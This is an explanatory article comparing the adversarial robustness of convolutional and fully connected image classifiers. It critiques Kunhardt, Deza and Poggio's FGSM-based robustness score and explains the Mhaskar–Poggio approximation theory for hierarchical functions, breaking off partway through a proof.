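# Convolutional and fully connected networks: adversarial robustness and the hierarchical-function argument

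## What are the two kinds of network, and what does it mean for one to be more robust?

An artificial neural network that classifies images is a function with many adjustable weights. It takes the pixel values of an image as a list of numbers, transforms that list layer by layer, and outputs one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights, usually by gradient descent, until the answers fit a set of labelled examples.

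In a fully connected network, every unit in a layer receives every output of the previous layer. In a convolutional network, which became the dominant design for image classification after 2012, each unit receives only a small patch of those outputs, and the layer applies the same small filter to every patch. Someone who knows the weights of either kind of network can usually make it misclassify an image with a change too small to notice.

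A line of theory by Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Tomaso Poggio and others holds that deep convolutional networks suit functions built in a hierarchy from small local functions. This might suggest that their wiring also makes them more robust to adversarial examples than fully connected networks, but judging that requires a definition of "more robust", and there are several.

### The layers

In both kinds of network, a layer multiplies its input, written as one long vector, by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the one that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a fully connected layer, every entry of the matrix is a weight that can be set independently. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) point out in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* that such a layer treats all the axes of an image alike and makes no use of which pixels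 are neighbours.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Take a one-dimensional "image" of five numbers and a filter with weights a, b and c. The matrix for this layer is

```
a  b  c  0  0
0  a  b  c  0
0  0  a  b  c
```

A convolution is a fully connected layer whose matrix is mostly zeros, with the same few weights repeated in every row. Dumoulin and Visin write out this matrix for a 3×3 filter on a 4×4 image. It has 4 rows and 16 columns; 36 of its 64 entries are filter weights, and only nine of those are distinct. A fully connected network with enough units can therefore compute anything a convolutional one can. If the two differ in robustness, the cause must be which functions training finds at a given size.

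The zeros and repeats greatly reduce the number of weights in a layer of realistic size. Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, has 32×32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers. Suppose a layer turns such an image into 64 channels of the same height and width, or 65,536 outputs. (A border of zeros around the image, known as same padding, keeps the output from shrinking.) A fully connected layer needs 3,072 × 65,536 = 201,326,592 weights. A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights for each of the 64 output channels, or 1,728 in total.

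That saving comes from two restrictions, locality and weight sharing. Locality means that each output depends on 27 inputs instead of 3,072, and weight sharing means that the layer uses the same filter weights at all 1,024 positions. A locally connected layer has the small filters without the sharing, and would need 1,728 × 1,024 = 1,769,472 weights here. *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2021) describes fully connected, locally connected and convolutional layers with one equation, in which output i is the sum over inputs j of w<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>. Setting w<sub>ij</sub> to zero whenever i and j are far apart makes the layer locally connected, and letting the weight depend only on i − j makes it convolutional. When Pogodin and colleagues removed weight sharing from a 20-layer network but kept the local filters, accuracy on CIFAR-10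 fell from 88.3% to 80.9%.

Weight sharing also builds a symmetry into the network. If the image moves one pixel to the left, the outputs of a convolutional layer move with it, apart from effects at the border. The sum of those outputs over all positions therefore stays the same, a property called shift invariance. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) uses a network of this kind and wraps the image round at the edges to make the invariance exact. A locally connected network with the same patches is shift invariant only if all its filters happen to be identical, so it has to learn the symmetry from data.

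Practical networks usually discard position in stages, by pooling. A pooling layer slides a window over the outputs and keeps only the largest or average value in each window. Small movements of a feature inside a window then make little or no difference to the layer's output.

The last component is the residual shortcut, which adds the input x of a group of layers to the group's output F(x). *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced it because very deep networks were hard to train. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a 34-layer network without shortcuts made more errors than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the reason. With a shortcut, the group only has to compute a correction to x, and if no correction is needed, training only has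 to push F(x) towards zero. Adding shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03% without adding any weights.

ResNet-50, a network from the same paper, has one 7×7 convolution, then 16 residual blocks of three convolutions each, then an average over all positions and a single fully connected layer that produces the scores. So even a standard "convolutional" network ends in a fully connected layer. He and colleagues note that shortcuts can also be used with fully connected layers. Comparing a small fully connected network with a ResNet-50 therefore varies filters, depth, pooling and shortcuts all at once.

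### Attacks and how to measure them

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input that the network misclassifies and that is close to a given image under some measure of distance. Most work uses one of two distances. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the change's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation size ε is the largest norm the attacker's change may have. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a common ℓ∞ budget is ε = 8/255, about 0.031, which lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

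Values of ε in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are not directly comparable. If every value in an image changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 length of the change grows with the square root of the number of values, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well above the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for that dataset. But an ℓ2 attacker may concentrate the whole 0.5 on a handful of pixels, changing them by more than the ℓ∞ limit allows.

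Clean accuracy is the share of test images the network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) reports adversarial error, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues define vulnerability as the probability that some permitted change alters the network's answer, whether or not that answer was right. These measures can disagree badly. For example, a network that gives the same answer to every image has zero vulnerability and zero adversarial error, but its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%.

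The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss L, the quantity that training makes small, with respect to the image x. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM then moves every value by the full ε in the harmful direction:

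x′ = x + ε · sign(∇<sub>x</sub>L)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, recomputing the gradient after each and bringing the image back inside the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. The extra steps make the attack stronger. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy as 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD, with both attacks at ε = 8/255.

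That network had already gone through adversarial training, in which the trainer attacks the examples afresh at each step and fits the network to the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimum over a maximum, choosing the weights that minimize the average loss when an attacker has made the permitted change to each image that maximizes its loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained on a mixture of clean and FGSM-attacked digits from the handwriting dataset MNIST, which cut the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, at large ε, networks trained against this one-step attack overfit to the narrow set of examples it produces and have no resistance to PGD.

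### The linear case

Why should tiny changes do so much damage? Goodfellow and colleagues start with a single linear score, s = w·x + b, whose sign decides between two classes. A change δ to the image moves the score by w·δ. If no value may move by more than ε, the worst choice is to move each one by exactly ε in the direction that its weight dictates, and the score then shifts by

ε × (|w<sub>1</sub>| + |w<sub>2</sub>| + … + |w<sub>n</sub>|)

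This is what FGSM does, and for a linear classifier no permitted change is worse. Suppose there are 3,072 weights, one for each value of a CIFAR-10 image, with an average size of 0.01. The absolute weights sum to 30.72, and at ε = 8/255 the score shifts by about 0.96. (The sum leaves out the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.)

Random noise of the same size has much less effect. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, and every weight has size 0.01, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017. An attacker who chooses the right signs moves it 55 times as far. The smallest ε that changes the class is the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. An image with a score of 0.5 therefore changes class at ε ≈ 0.016, or roughly 4/255.

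A deep network is not linear, but its gradient takes the place of w. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient, and they relate this sum to the size of the image. For each MNIST test image, Cubuk and colleagues compared the smallest successful ε with its linear prediction, and found close agreement where that ε was small. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones. It also finds that an image and its FGSM version do not lie on the same linear piece of the network, although the simplest form of the linear explanation requires them to. The arithmetic above is therefore best taken as a guide to small perturbations.

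### When gradients mislead the attacker

Measured robust accuracy reflects only the failures that a particular attack finds. It is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and the bound is loose if the attack is weak.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that a network can look robust to PGD merely because its class scores are large. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the highest score the highest, so the network's decisions and adversarial examples stay the same. But the probability it computes for its chosen class is now so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the scores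 by a constant.

Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has fooled many of them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at one major conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on it; with adapted attacks they defeated six completely and one in part. They list five warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step one
- an attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with it
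- an attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed
- a larger ε does not bring more success.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that these five signs do not cover every case of gradient obfuscation, so a network that shows none of them may still have obfuscated gradients.

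The usual remedy is to run several different attacks and count an image as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines two self-tuning versions of PGD, another gradient-based attack, and Square, which uses no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack lowered the measured robust accuracy of 13 by over ten percentage points.

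Single attacks can give very different results on the same network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that a ResNet-152 trained on photographs of faces with a privacy defence kept 88.8% accuracy under Square but 0.9% under a version of PGD. Here the gradient-free attack, Square, overstated the network's robustness. Without the defence, the network had 95.8% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack at ε = 0.031.

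Two networks with different architectures may differ in the scale of their scores, or in how well they preserve gradients across many layers, for reasons unrelated to how close their decision boundaries lie to the images. A gap in robust accuracy under FGSM alone, or under one fixed version of PGD, could come from these differences or from a difference in distance to the boundary.

### Three questions that look like one

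In the plainest sense, the less robust of two networks is the one that fails at a smaller perturbation. The natural way to compare them is to plot the error of each against the perturbation size ε. Cubuk and colleagues did this for thousands of fully connected and simple convolutional networks on MNIST. For small ε, the error grew almost in proportion to ε in every network. In that range, architectures can differ mainly in the height of the curve.

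Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the norm used to measure the perturbation, even when both are linear. Suppose classifier A has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, classifier B has ten weights of size 1 and zeros elsewhere, and both give some image a score of 0.6. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255 can shift A's score by 0.96 and B's by 0.31, which is enough to fool only A. An ℓ2 attack with ε = 0.5 can shift A's score by 0.28 and B's by 1.58, so it fools B instead.

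Another question is which kind of network people can train to resist attacks. The evidence so far concerns a network's size more than how its units are connected. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained convolutional networks of increasing width and found that capacity was crucial. Small networks that learned the ordinary task well failed under PGD training, giving the same answer for every input.

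Making a network more resistant also lowers its clean accuracy. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. Among these, the CIFAR-10 model most robust to ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy. Resistance to one kind of attack also does not necessarily carry over to others. Athalye and colleagues caution that training on ℓ∞ examples alone gives only limited protection under other distances, although Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained this way, kept considerable resistance to ℓ2 attacks.

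## When a one-hidden-layer network was attacked beside a ResNet-50, which held up better?

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, attacked ordinarily trained networks of three designs: a ResNet-50, the early convolutional network LeNet, and a fully connected network with one hidden layer. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the fully trained ResNet-50 kept the largest share of its accuracy and the fully connected network the smallest. However, the experiment was designed to compare datasets and tasks, and problems with its choice of networks, measure of robustness and attack seriously weaken it as evidence about architectures.

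### The networks and their training

The fully connected network feeds the 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image into 7,500 hidden units, which feed ten outputs. The first layer has 3,072 × 7,500 = 23,040,000 weights and the second has 75,000. With one added constant per unit, the total is 23,122,510 parameters, compared with about 23.5 million for a ResNet-50 with ten outputs. Kunhardt and colleagues chose 7,500 hidden units to bring the two totals to the same order of magnitude. LeNet, a 1989 design for reading handwritten digits, has far fewer parameters than either.

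The fully connected network had only one hidden layer so that, unlike a convolutional network, it would have no bias towards hierarchical functions. The paper cites theorems by Mhaskar, Poggio and others on what deep networks can approximate efficiently. The choice makes sense if the aim is a network as different as possible from the kind the theory favours, but the network then differs from the ResNet-50 in depth as well as in how its units are connected. The experiment included neither a fully connected network with many layers nor a convolutional network with one, either of which would have helped to separate the effects of depth and connectivity.

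Kunhardt and colleagues trained each design 20 times on each dataset, each time from different random starting weights. They reused the same 20 sets of starting weights for every dataset, so that a lucky start could not favour one dataset over another. To make this possible, they enlarged the MNIST digits to 32×32 pixels and gave them three colour channels. They used no adversarial training and no data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images, such as shifted or mirrored ones).

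Training settings were the same across datasets but not across designs. The ResNet-50s trained for 125 epochs, or passes through the training images, with an initial learning rate of 0.1. The other networks trained for 300 epochs with an initial learning rate of 0.01. The learning rate sets the size of each gradient descent step. These settings had worked best in preliminary runs, and the ResNet-50s reached high accuracy sooner. The difference in settings doesn't affect comparisons between MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it could account for some of any difference between a ResNet-50 and a LeNet.

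Kunhardt and colleagues made a third dataset by averaging MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, pixel by pixel. They trained some networks to identify the digit in each blended image and others to identify the object. Both groups used the same kind of image, so any difference in robustness between them had to come from the task.

### The measure R

The attack was FGSM, at ε = 0.0125, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. To turn the resulting accuracies into one number, Kunhardt and colleagues defined

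R = (area under f between ε<sub>0</sub> and ε<sub>1</sub>) / (f(ε<sub>0</sub>) × (ε<sub>1</sub> − ε<sub>0</sub>))

where f(ε) is the network's accuracy under an attack of size ε. Here ε<sub>0</sub> is 0 and ε<sub>1</sub> is 0.3, so f(ε<sub>0</sub>) is the clean accuracy. They estimated the area by joining the measured points with straight lines. R is then the average share of its clean accuracy that a network keeps over the whole range of attacks. A network that the attack never affects has R = 1, and one that gets nearly everything wrong at every ε has R close to 0.

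They divided the area by clean accuracy because a ResNet-50 reached about 99% on MNIST but only about 80% on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The undivided area would have favored the MNIST networks for their higher clean accuracy, regardless of how well they withstood attacks.

Measuring at many values of ε is good practice. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four versions of one convolutional network, each trained differently to resist attacks. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained version had the lowest error at ε = 1/255 (38%) and the highest at 8/255 (92%), so a test at a single ε could have ranked it first or last. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) likewise recommends tracing the whole curve of accuracy against ε, using attacks that look for the smallest successful change to each image. The remedy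 in both papers is the curve itself, whereas R reduces the curve to one average. If two curves cross, either can have the higher average.

### The scores

These are the average values of R at the end of training. "Pretraining" means that the network was first fully trained on the other dataset.

| Training data and task | ResNet-50 | LeNet | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.572 | 0.521 | 0.313 |
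| CIFAR-10 | 0.139 | 0.097 | 0.034 |
| Blends, naming the object | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| MNIST, after pretraining on CIFAR-10 | 0.569 | 0.503 | 0.321 |
| CIFAR-10, after pretraining on MNIST | 0.115 | 0.109 | 0.032 |

In the task of naming the digit in a blend, the ResNet-50s ended at 0.296 and the fully connected networks at 0.150. LeNet was at 0.255 late in training.

The main findings of Kunhardt and colleagues concern the rows of this table. Every design was far more robust on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, about four times more for the ResNet-50 and nine times more for the fully connected network. On the blends, networks that classified digits were more robust than those that classified objects. Scores were generally lower on the blends than on the original datasets, and Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the kind of image matters as well as the task. Part of that drop may occur simply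 because averaging a digit with a photograph halves the digit's contrast, which makes a change of a given ε twice as large relative to the digit.

The fully connected network came last in every setting, usually by a wide margin. The order of the two convolutional networks varied more. LeNet was slightly ahead of the ResNet-50 at naming objects in blends and almost level with it on CIFAR-10 after pretraining.

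A caption in the paper describes the ResNet-50 as apparently the most robust of the three networks, "independent of learning dynamics", but the paper doesn't test whether its lead is statistically significant. The paper uses Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the variation between runs would explain, only to compare datasets, tasks and pretraining within a single network design. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to run the same test across designs. At the end of ordinary training, the ResNet-50's lead over LeNet is 5.6 times its standard error on MNIST and 4.8 times on CIFAR-10, too large to be plausibly explained by luck in the starting weights. For the objects in blends, and for CIFAR-10 after pretraining, the gap is less than 1.5 times its standard error, which is well within ordinary variation.

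The description "independent of learning dynamics" does not match the tables. Kunhardt and colleagues attacked the networks at six points during training. On MNIST, LeNet scored higher than the ResNet-50 after 1, 10, 25 and 50 epochs, with 0.544 against 0.405 after 50. After one epoch, even the fully connected network scored higher than the ResNet-50, with 0.272 against 0.243.

On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 was ahead of LeNet after 1, 10 and 25 epochs, but by epoch 50 the two were nearly level, at 0.062 and 0.063. The ResNet-50's final lead on both datasets came between epochs 100 and 125, the end of its training, when its average rose from 0.487 to 0.572 on MNIST and from 0.076 to 0.139 on CIFAR-10. At epoch 100, it was still below LeNet's final score on both. The standard deviation on CIFAR-10 grew from 0.004 to 0.038 over the same 25 epochs, so the rise must have been very uneven across the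 20 runs. The learning rate does not seem responsible, since its only scheduled drop came halfway through training. The paper does not explain the late rise.

The fully connected network's score changed more smoothly. On MNIST it rose gradually from 0.272 to 0.313. On CIFAR-10 it fell at every checkpoint, from 0.087 after one epoch to 0.034 after 300, while both convolutional networks' scores fell and then partly recovered.

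### What the scores can hide

How much of this reflects resistance to small changes? The paper does not work through what its choice of test points implies, but the arithmetic is short. Write a(ε) for the share of clean accuracy that remains at ε. Joining the measured points with straight lines gives

```
R = 0.021 + 0.042 a(0.0125) + 0.063 a(0.025) + 0.125 a(0.05)
    + 0.167 [a(0.1) + a(0.15) + a(0.2) + a(0.25)] + 0.083 a(0.3)
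```

The constant 0.021 comes from the unattacked images, on which every network keeps all of its clean accuracy, so a network whose accuracy falls to zero at the smallest nonzero ε still scores 0.021. The five largest values of ε account for three quarters of the total weight, and the smallest of these five, 0.1, is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The two test points within that budget account for about a tenth of the weight.

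A network with 80% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 might fall at the first step to 10%, the accuracy of guessing among ten classes, and stay there. It would keep an eighth of its clean accuracy at every ε, and its score would be 0.021 + 0.979 × 0.125 = 0.143. The ResNet-50 scored 0.139 on CIFAR-10, which a network with no resistance to the attack could have matched.

A network could keep 60% of its clean accuracy at ε = 0.0125 and 0.025 and get everything wrong beyond that. It would score only 0.083, even though it resists small changes.

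The fully connected network scored 0.034 on CIFAR-10, only 0.013 above the minimum. Even if all of that 0.013 came from the five largest values of ε, the network would have kept less than 2% of its clean accuracy there on average, far below what guessing would achieve. So both networks could have failed at the first step and still produced the CIFAR-10 gap between 0.139 and 0.034, if large attacks left the ResNet-50 guessing and made the fully connected network wrong almost every time. These two outcomes are about equally bad for anyone who wants to use the network.

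Kunhardt and colleagues note that at high ε the image can saturate and accuracy can drift towards chance, and that some of their CIFAR-10 curves show such a rebound. True robust accuracy cannot rebound, because an attacker with a larger budget can still make a smaller change, so a rebound is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. FGSM does not try smaller changes, because it always moves every pixel by the full amount. A simple correction would be to record, at each ε, the lowest accuracy found at that ε or any smaller one.

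Another correction is to subtract the chance level. *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness* (2019) had already proposed measuring the area between a network's accuracy curve and a naive classifier's, with no fixed upper limit on ε. One ResNet-44 in that paper scores 0.0197. The imaginary network that drops from 80% to guessing at ε = 0.0125 would score 0.0044. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), from the same month as the experiment, also proposes measuring the area under the accuracy curve, but up to a chosen maximum ε.

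Dividing by clean accuracy also gives a higher R to the less accurate of two networks that perform equally well under attack. If one network has 90% clean accuracy, another has 60%, and every attack leaves both with 30%, R is 0.35 for the first and 0.51 for the second. In the extreme case, a network that gives the same answer to every image has a perfect R of 1. Kunhardt and colleagues warn that R would be misleading if two datasets had different numbers of classes, and therefore different chance levels. They do not discuss networks with different clean accuracies on the same dataset, where the same problem arises.

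This probably distorts the scores from early in training. After one epoch on the blended digits, the ResNet-50s averaged 0.252 with a standard deviation of 0.268. For a score that lies between 0 and 1, a spread that wide suggests that a few runs scored very high, as they would if they had learned almost nothing and gave nearly the same answer every time. (Kunhardt and colleagues attribute the wide spread to the fact that no blend appeared twice in training.)

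The MNIST result is more convincing. When clean accuracy is 99%, guessing at every ε adds only about 0.10 to the score, but the gap between the ResNet-50 and the fully connected network is 0.26. Most of that gap must come from images that the ResNet-50 still recognized under FGSM and the fully connected network did not.

### Why a stronger attack could change the order

Kunhardt and colleagues chose FGSM because it needed little compute, which let them train and attack hundreds of networks, and because it fooled the networks well enough in preliminary tests. They argue that a study that proposes no defence does not need a stronger attack, and they leave PGD to future work. But a weak attack can overstate one design's robustness more than another's, which would change the ranking.

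*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes how this happens. Where the loss curves sharply near an image, FGSM's linear approximation fails and its single step lands in the wrong place. The paper reports this in networks trained against FGSM, and the networks of Kunhardt and colleagues were not trained that way. But ordinary training does not rule it out. In *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018), an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 93.1% accuracy on clean images, 55.2% under FGSM and 2.6% under PGD. FGSM changed each pixel value by 4 on a 0–255 scale, while PGD took twelve steps of size 1. Some of the difference may therefore come from PGD making a larger total change, but hardly all of it.

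Network size may also matter. Mądry and colleagues found that widening an ordinarily trained convolutional network made it more resistant to one-step attacks, especially at small ε. They say that testing with FGSM alone is not fully reliable, and cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That cannot be true robustness, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can make any image uniformly grey. They add that at small ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM and PGD to find similar adversarial examples. Most of the weight in R is on values of ε well outside that range.

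On CIFAR-10, a proper attack would probably remove most of the differences between the three designs. Risse and colleagues also used PGD to attack an ordinarily trained network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Its error was 60% at ε = 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. Of the eight attacked points that enter R, only the first, at about 3.2/255, is below 4/255. Such a network would therefore score close to the minimum of 0.021, and a ranking of several such networks would depend almost entirely on that one point. The fully connected network's score of 0.034 can fall by at most 0.013, while the ResNet-50's can fall by 0.118, so the two could end up level or in the opposite order.

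On MNIST, the outcome under PGD is harder to guess. FGSM is the best possible attack on a linear classifier, so it might work better against a network with one hidden layer than against one with fifty layers. If so, switching to PGD would lower the ResNet-50's score by more than the fully connected network's. But the gap between the two networks is large, and the fully connected network would lose accuracy too.

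### Later tests

Kunhardt and colleagues released their work in February 2021 as a memo of MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines. Kunhardt's website lists it only as a memo under review at a conference. No published study appears to have replicated the comparison between the three designs.

The nearest thing is a student project, which Pogrebitskiy and Wyant, in *Adversarial Robustness of Different Network Structures For DS 4440*, carried out for a university course. They trained five networks on MNIST and attacked them at ε = 0.2. A network with one hidden layer was the least accurate of the five under both FGSM and PGD:

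| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 98.8% | 52.5% | 19.0% |
| VGG | 99.5% | 78.7% | 22.5% |
| LeNet | 99.3% | 81.8% | 30.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.4% | 78.2% | 36.6% |
| ResNet | 99.3% | 76.0% | 41.6% |

VGG and GoogLeNet are two other deep convolutional designs. Under the stronger attack, LeNet fell from first to third among the convolutional networks, and the ResNet rose from last to first. The fully connected network still trailed VGG, but by less than four percentage points instead of 26.

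This is weak support for the ranking of Kunhardt and colleagues. Pogrebitskiy and Wyant report a single set of results for each network, and their figures for PGD and a closely related attack are identical to four decimal places in every row, which makes it doubtful that they ran two separate attacks. The accuracies are also strangely high. In *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training*, an ordinarily trained MNIST network kept only 9.2% accuracy under FGSM at the same stated ε, and none under PGD. The two papers' results are hard to reconcile unless the networks or the scale of the pixel values differed greatly.

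Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2024) tested much smaller fully connected networks on MNIST in *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units had 91.6% clean accuracy, which FGSM reduced to 32.9% at ε = 0.05, 2.6% at 0.1 and almost zero from 0.15 on. Its R over the range from 0 to 0.3 is about 0.15, half the 0.313 of the network with 7,500 units. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in size, training and image format, and Hou and colleagues tested fewer values of ε. Still, these two fully connected networks, each with one hidden layer, differ in R by 0.16, compared with a gap of 0.21 between LeNet and the fully connected network in the experiment.

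A stronger attack, ten-step PGD, has also produced the opposite ranking. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) found fully connected networks more robust than convolutional ones under this attack on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and photographs of house numbers.

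## What does the hierarchical-function argument prove?

Kunhardt and colleagues used a single hidden layer because of theorems about which functions a network of limited size can approximate. Mhaskar, Poggio and several co-authors published these theorems in 2016 and 2017, and *Why and When Can Deep-but Not Shallow-networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account. The theorems only establish how many units a network needs to approximate a function. A network with enough units may still never learn the function from examples, and the proofs do not deal with adversarial examples.

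The theorems establish that a deep network with the right local connections can approximate a hierarchical function with few units. The other half of the argument, that a shallow network would need far more units, has much weaker support, and one of the theorems offered for it fails.

### How size depends on accuracy

Let f be a function of n variables, each between −1 and 1, and let P be a network that is supposed to imitate it. The error of P is the largest difference between f(x) and P(x) over all inputs x. The degree of approximation is the smallest error that networks of a given kind can achieve with N units:

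dist(f, V<sub>N</sub>) = inf<sub>P in V<sub>N</sub></sub> max<sub>x</sub> |f(x) − P(x)|

Here V<sub>N</sub> is the set of all networks of that kind with N units. (The "inf" allows for an error that networks can approach without ever reaching it.)

How fast this error falls as N grows depends on f. Poggio and colleagues assume that f has continuous partial derivatives up to order m, and that the largest absolute values of f and of all these derivatives add up to at most 1. A larger m means a smoother function. For every function in this class, a shallow network achieves accuracy η with a number of units of order

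η<sup>−n/m</sup>

The exponent n/m comes from approximating the function with a polynomial. A polynomial of degree q in n variables has about q<sup>n</sup> terms, and a shallow network with about q<sup>n</sup> units can approximate it to any accuracy. A function with m derivatives lies within about q<sup>−m</sup> of some polynomial of degree q. If the error is η = q<sup>−m</sup>, then q<sup>n</sup> = η<sup>−n/m</sup>, so about η<sup>−n/m</sup> units are enough.

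With m = 2 and η = 0.1, the number of units grows tenfold with every two additional variables, and this exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality.

### Functions built as a tree

Now suppose that f is a function of eight variables that can be computed in three steps:

```
step 1:   u1 = g1(x1, x2)   u2 = g2(x3, x4)   u3 = g3(x5, x6)   u4 = g4(x7, x8)
step 2:   v1 = g5(u1, u2)   v2 = g6(u3, u4)
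step 3:   f  = g7(v1, v2)
```

Each of the seven constituent functions takes two numbers and returns one. The first four each combine a pair of neighbouring variables, the next two combine those results, and the last produces the output. Poggio and colleagues call such a function hierarchically local. If the number of variables n is a power of two, the tree has n − 1 constituent functions, or nodes.

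A deep network can copy this structure by using a small one-hidden-layer network with two inputs in place of each node. If every constituent function has m derivatives, bounded as before, the whole network needs a number of units of order

(n − 1) η<sup>−2/m</sup>

The number of units required grows exponentially with the number of variables in a shallow network but only linearly in the tree. For m = 2 and η = 0.1, ignoring constants, eight variables require 10<sup>4</sup> units in a shallow network and 7 × 10 = 70 in the tree. With 64 variables, the shallow network requires 10<sup>32</sup> units and the tree 630.

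Those constants depend on n, m and the nonlinearity, so the figures show how the bounds grow and are not real unit counts. The contrast also depends on f having few derivatives relative to its number of variables. If f and its constituents have eight derivatives instead of two, the eight-variable figures become 10 units for the shallow network and about 12 for the tree. Poggio and colleagues express this with the effective dimension of a class of functions, which is D if order η<sup>−D</sup> parameters are enough for every function in the class. Functions of n variables with m derivatives have effective dimension n/m, and the tree functions have 2/m.

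The structure does not have to be a binary tree. It can be any directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. If node v takes d<sub>v</sub> inputs and its function has m<sub>v</sub> derivatives, the deep network needs on the order of

Σ<sub>v</sub> η<sup>−d<sub>v</sub>/m<sub>v</sub></sup>

units. Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap (2026), in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning*, give an example with five variables in which several nodes share an input, as neighbouring patches do in a convolutional layer. It has five nodes with two inputs and two nodes with three. At m = 2 and η = 0.1, these need 5 × 10 + 2 × 31.6 ≈ 113 units, against 316 for a shallow network.

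The original theorem requires an infinitely differentiable nonlinearity that is not a polynomial. This excludes the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because it has a corner. Poggio and colleagues give a separate version for ReLU networks. For a function whose output changes at most L times as fast as its input, a shallow network needs on the order of (η/L)<sup>−n</sup> units, and a tree-shaped network needs on the order of (n − 1)(η/L)<sup>−2</sup> units.

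### The proof

The proof applies the shallow theorem to one node at a time. Each node has only two variables, so a network with order η<sup>−2/m</sup> units can approximate its function to within η. There are n − 1 nodes, so the total is of order (n − 1)η<sup>−2/m</sup> units. The last step is to check that the errors do not grow too large when the output of one approximate node becomes the input of another.

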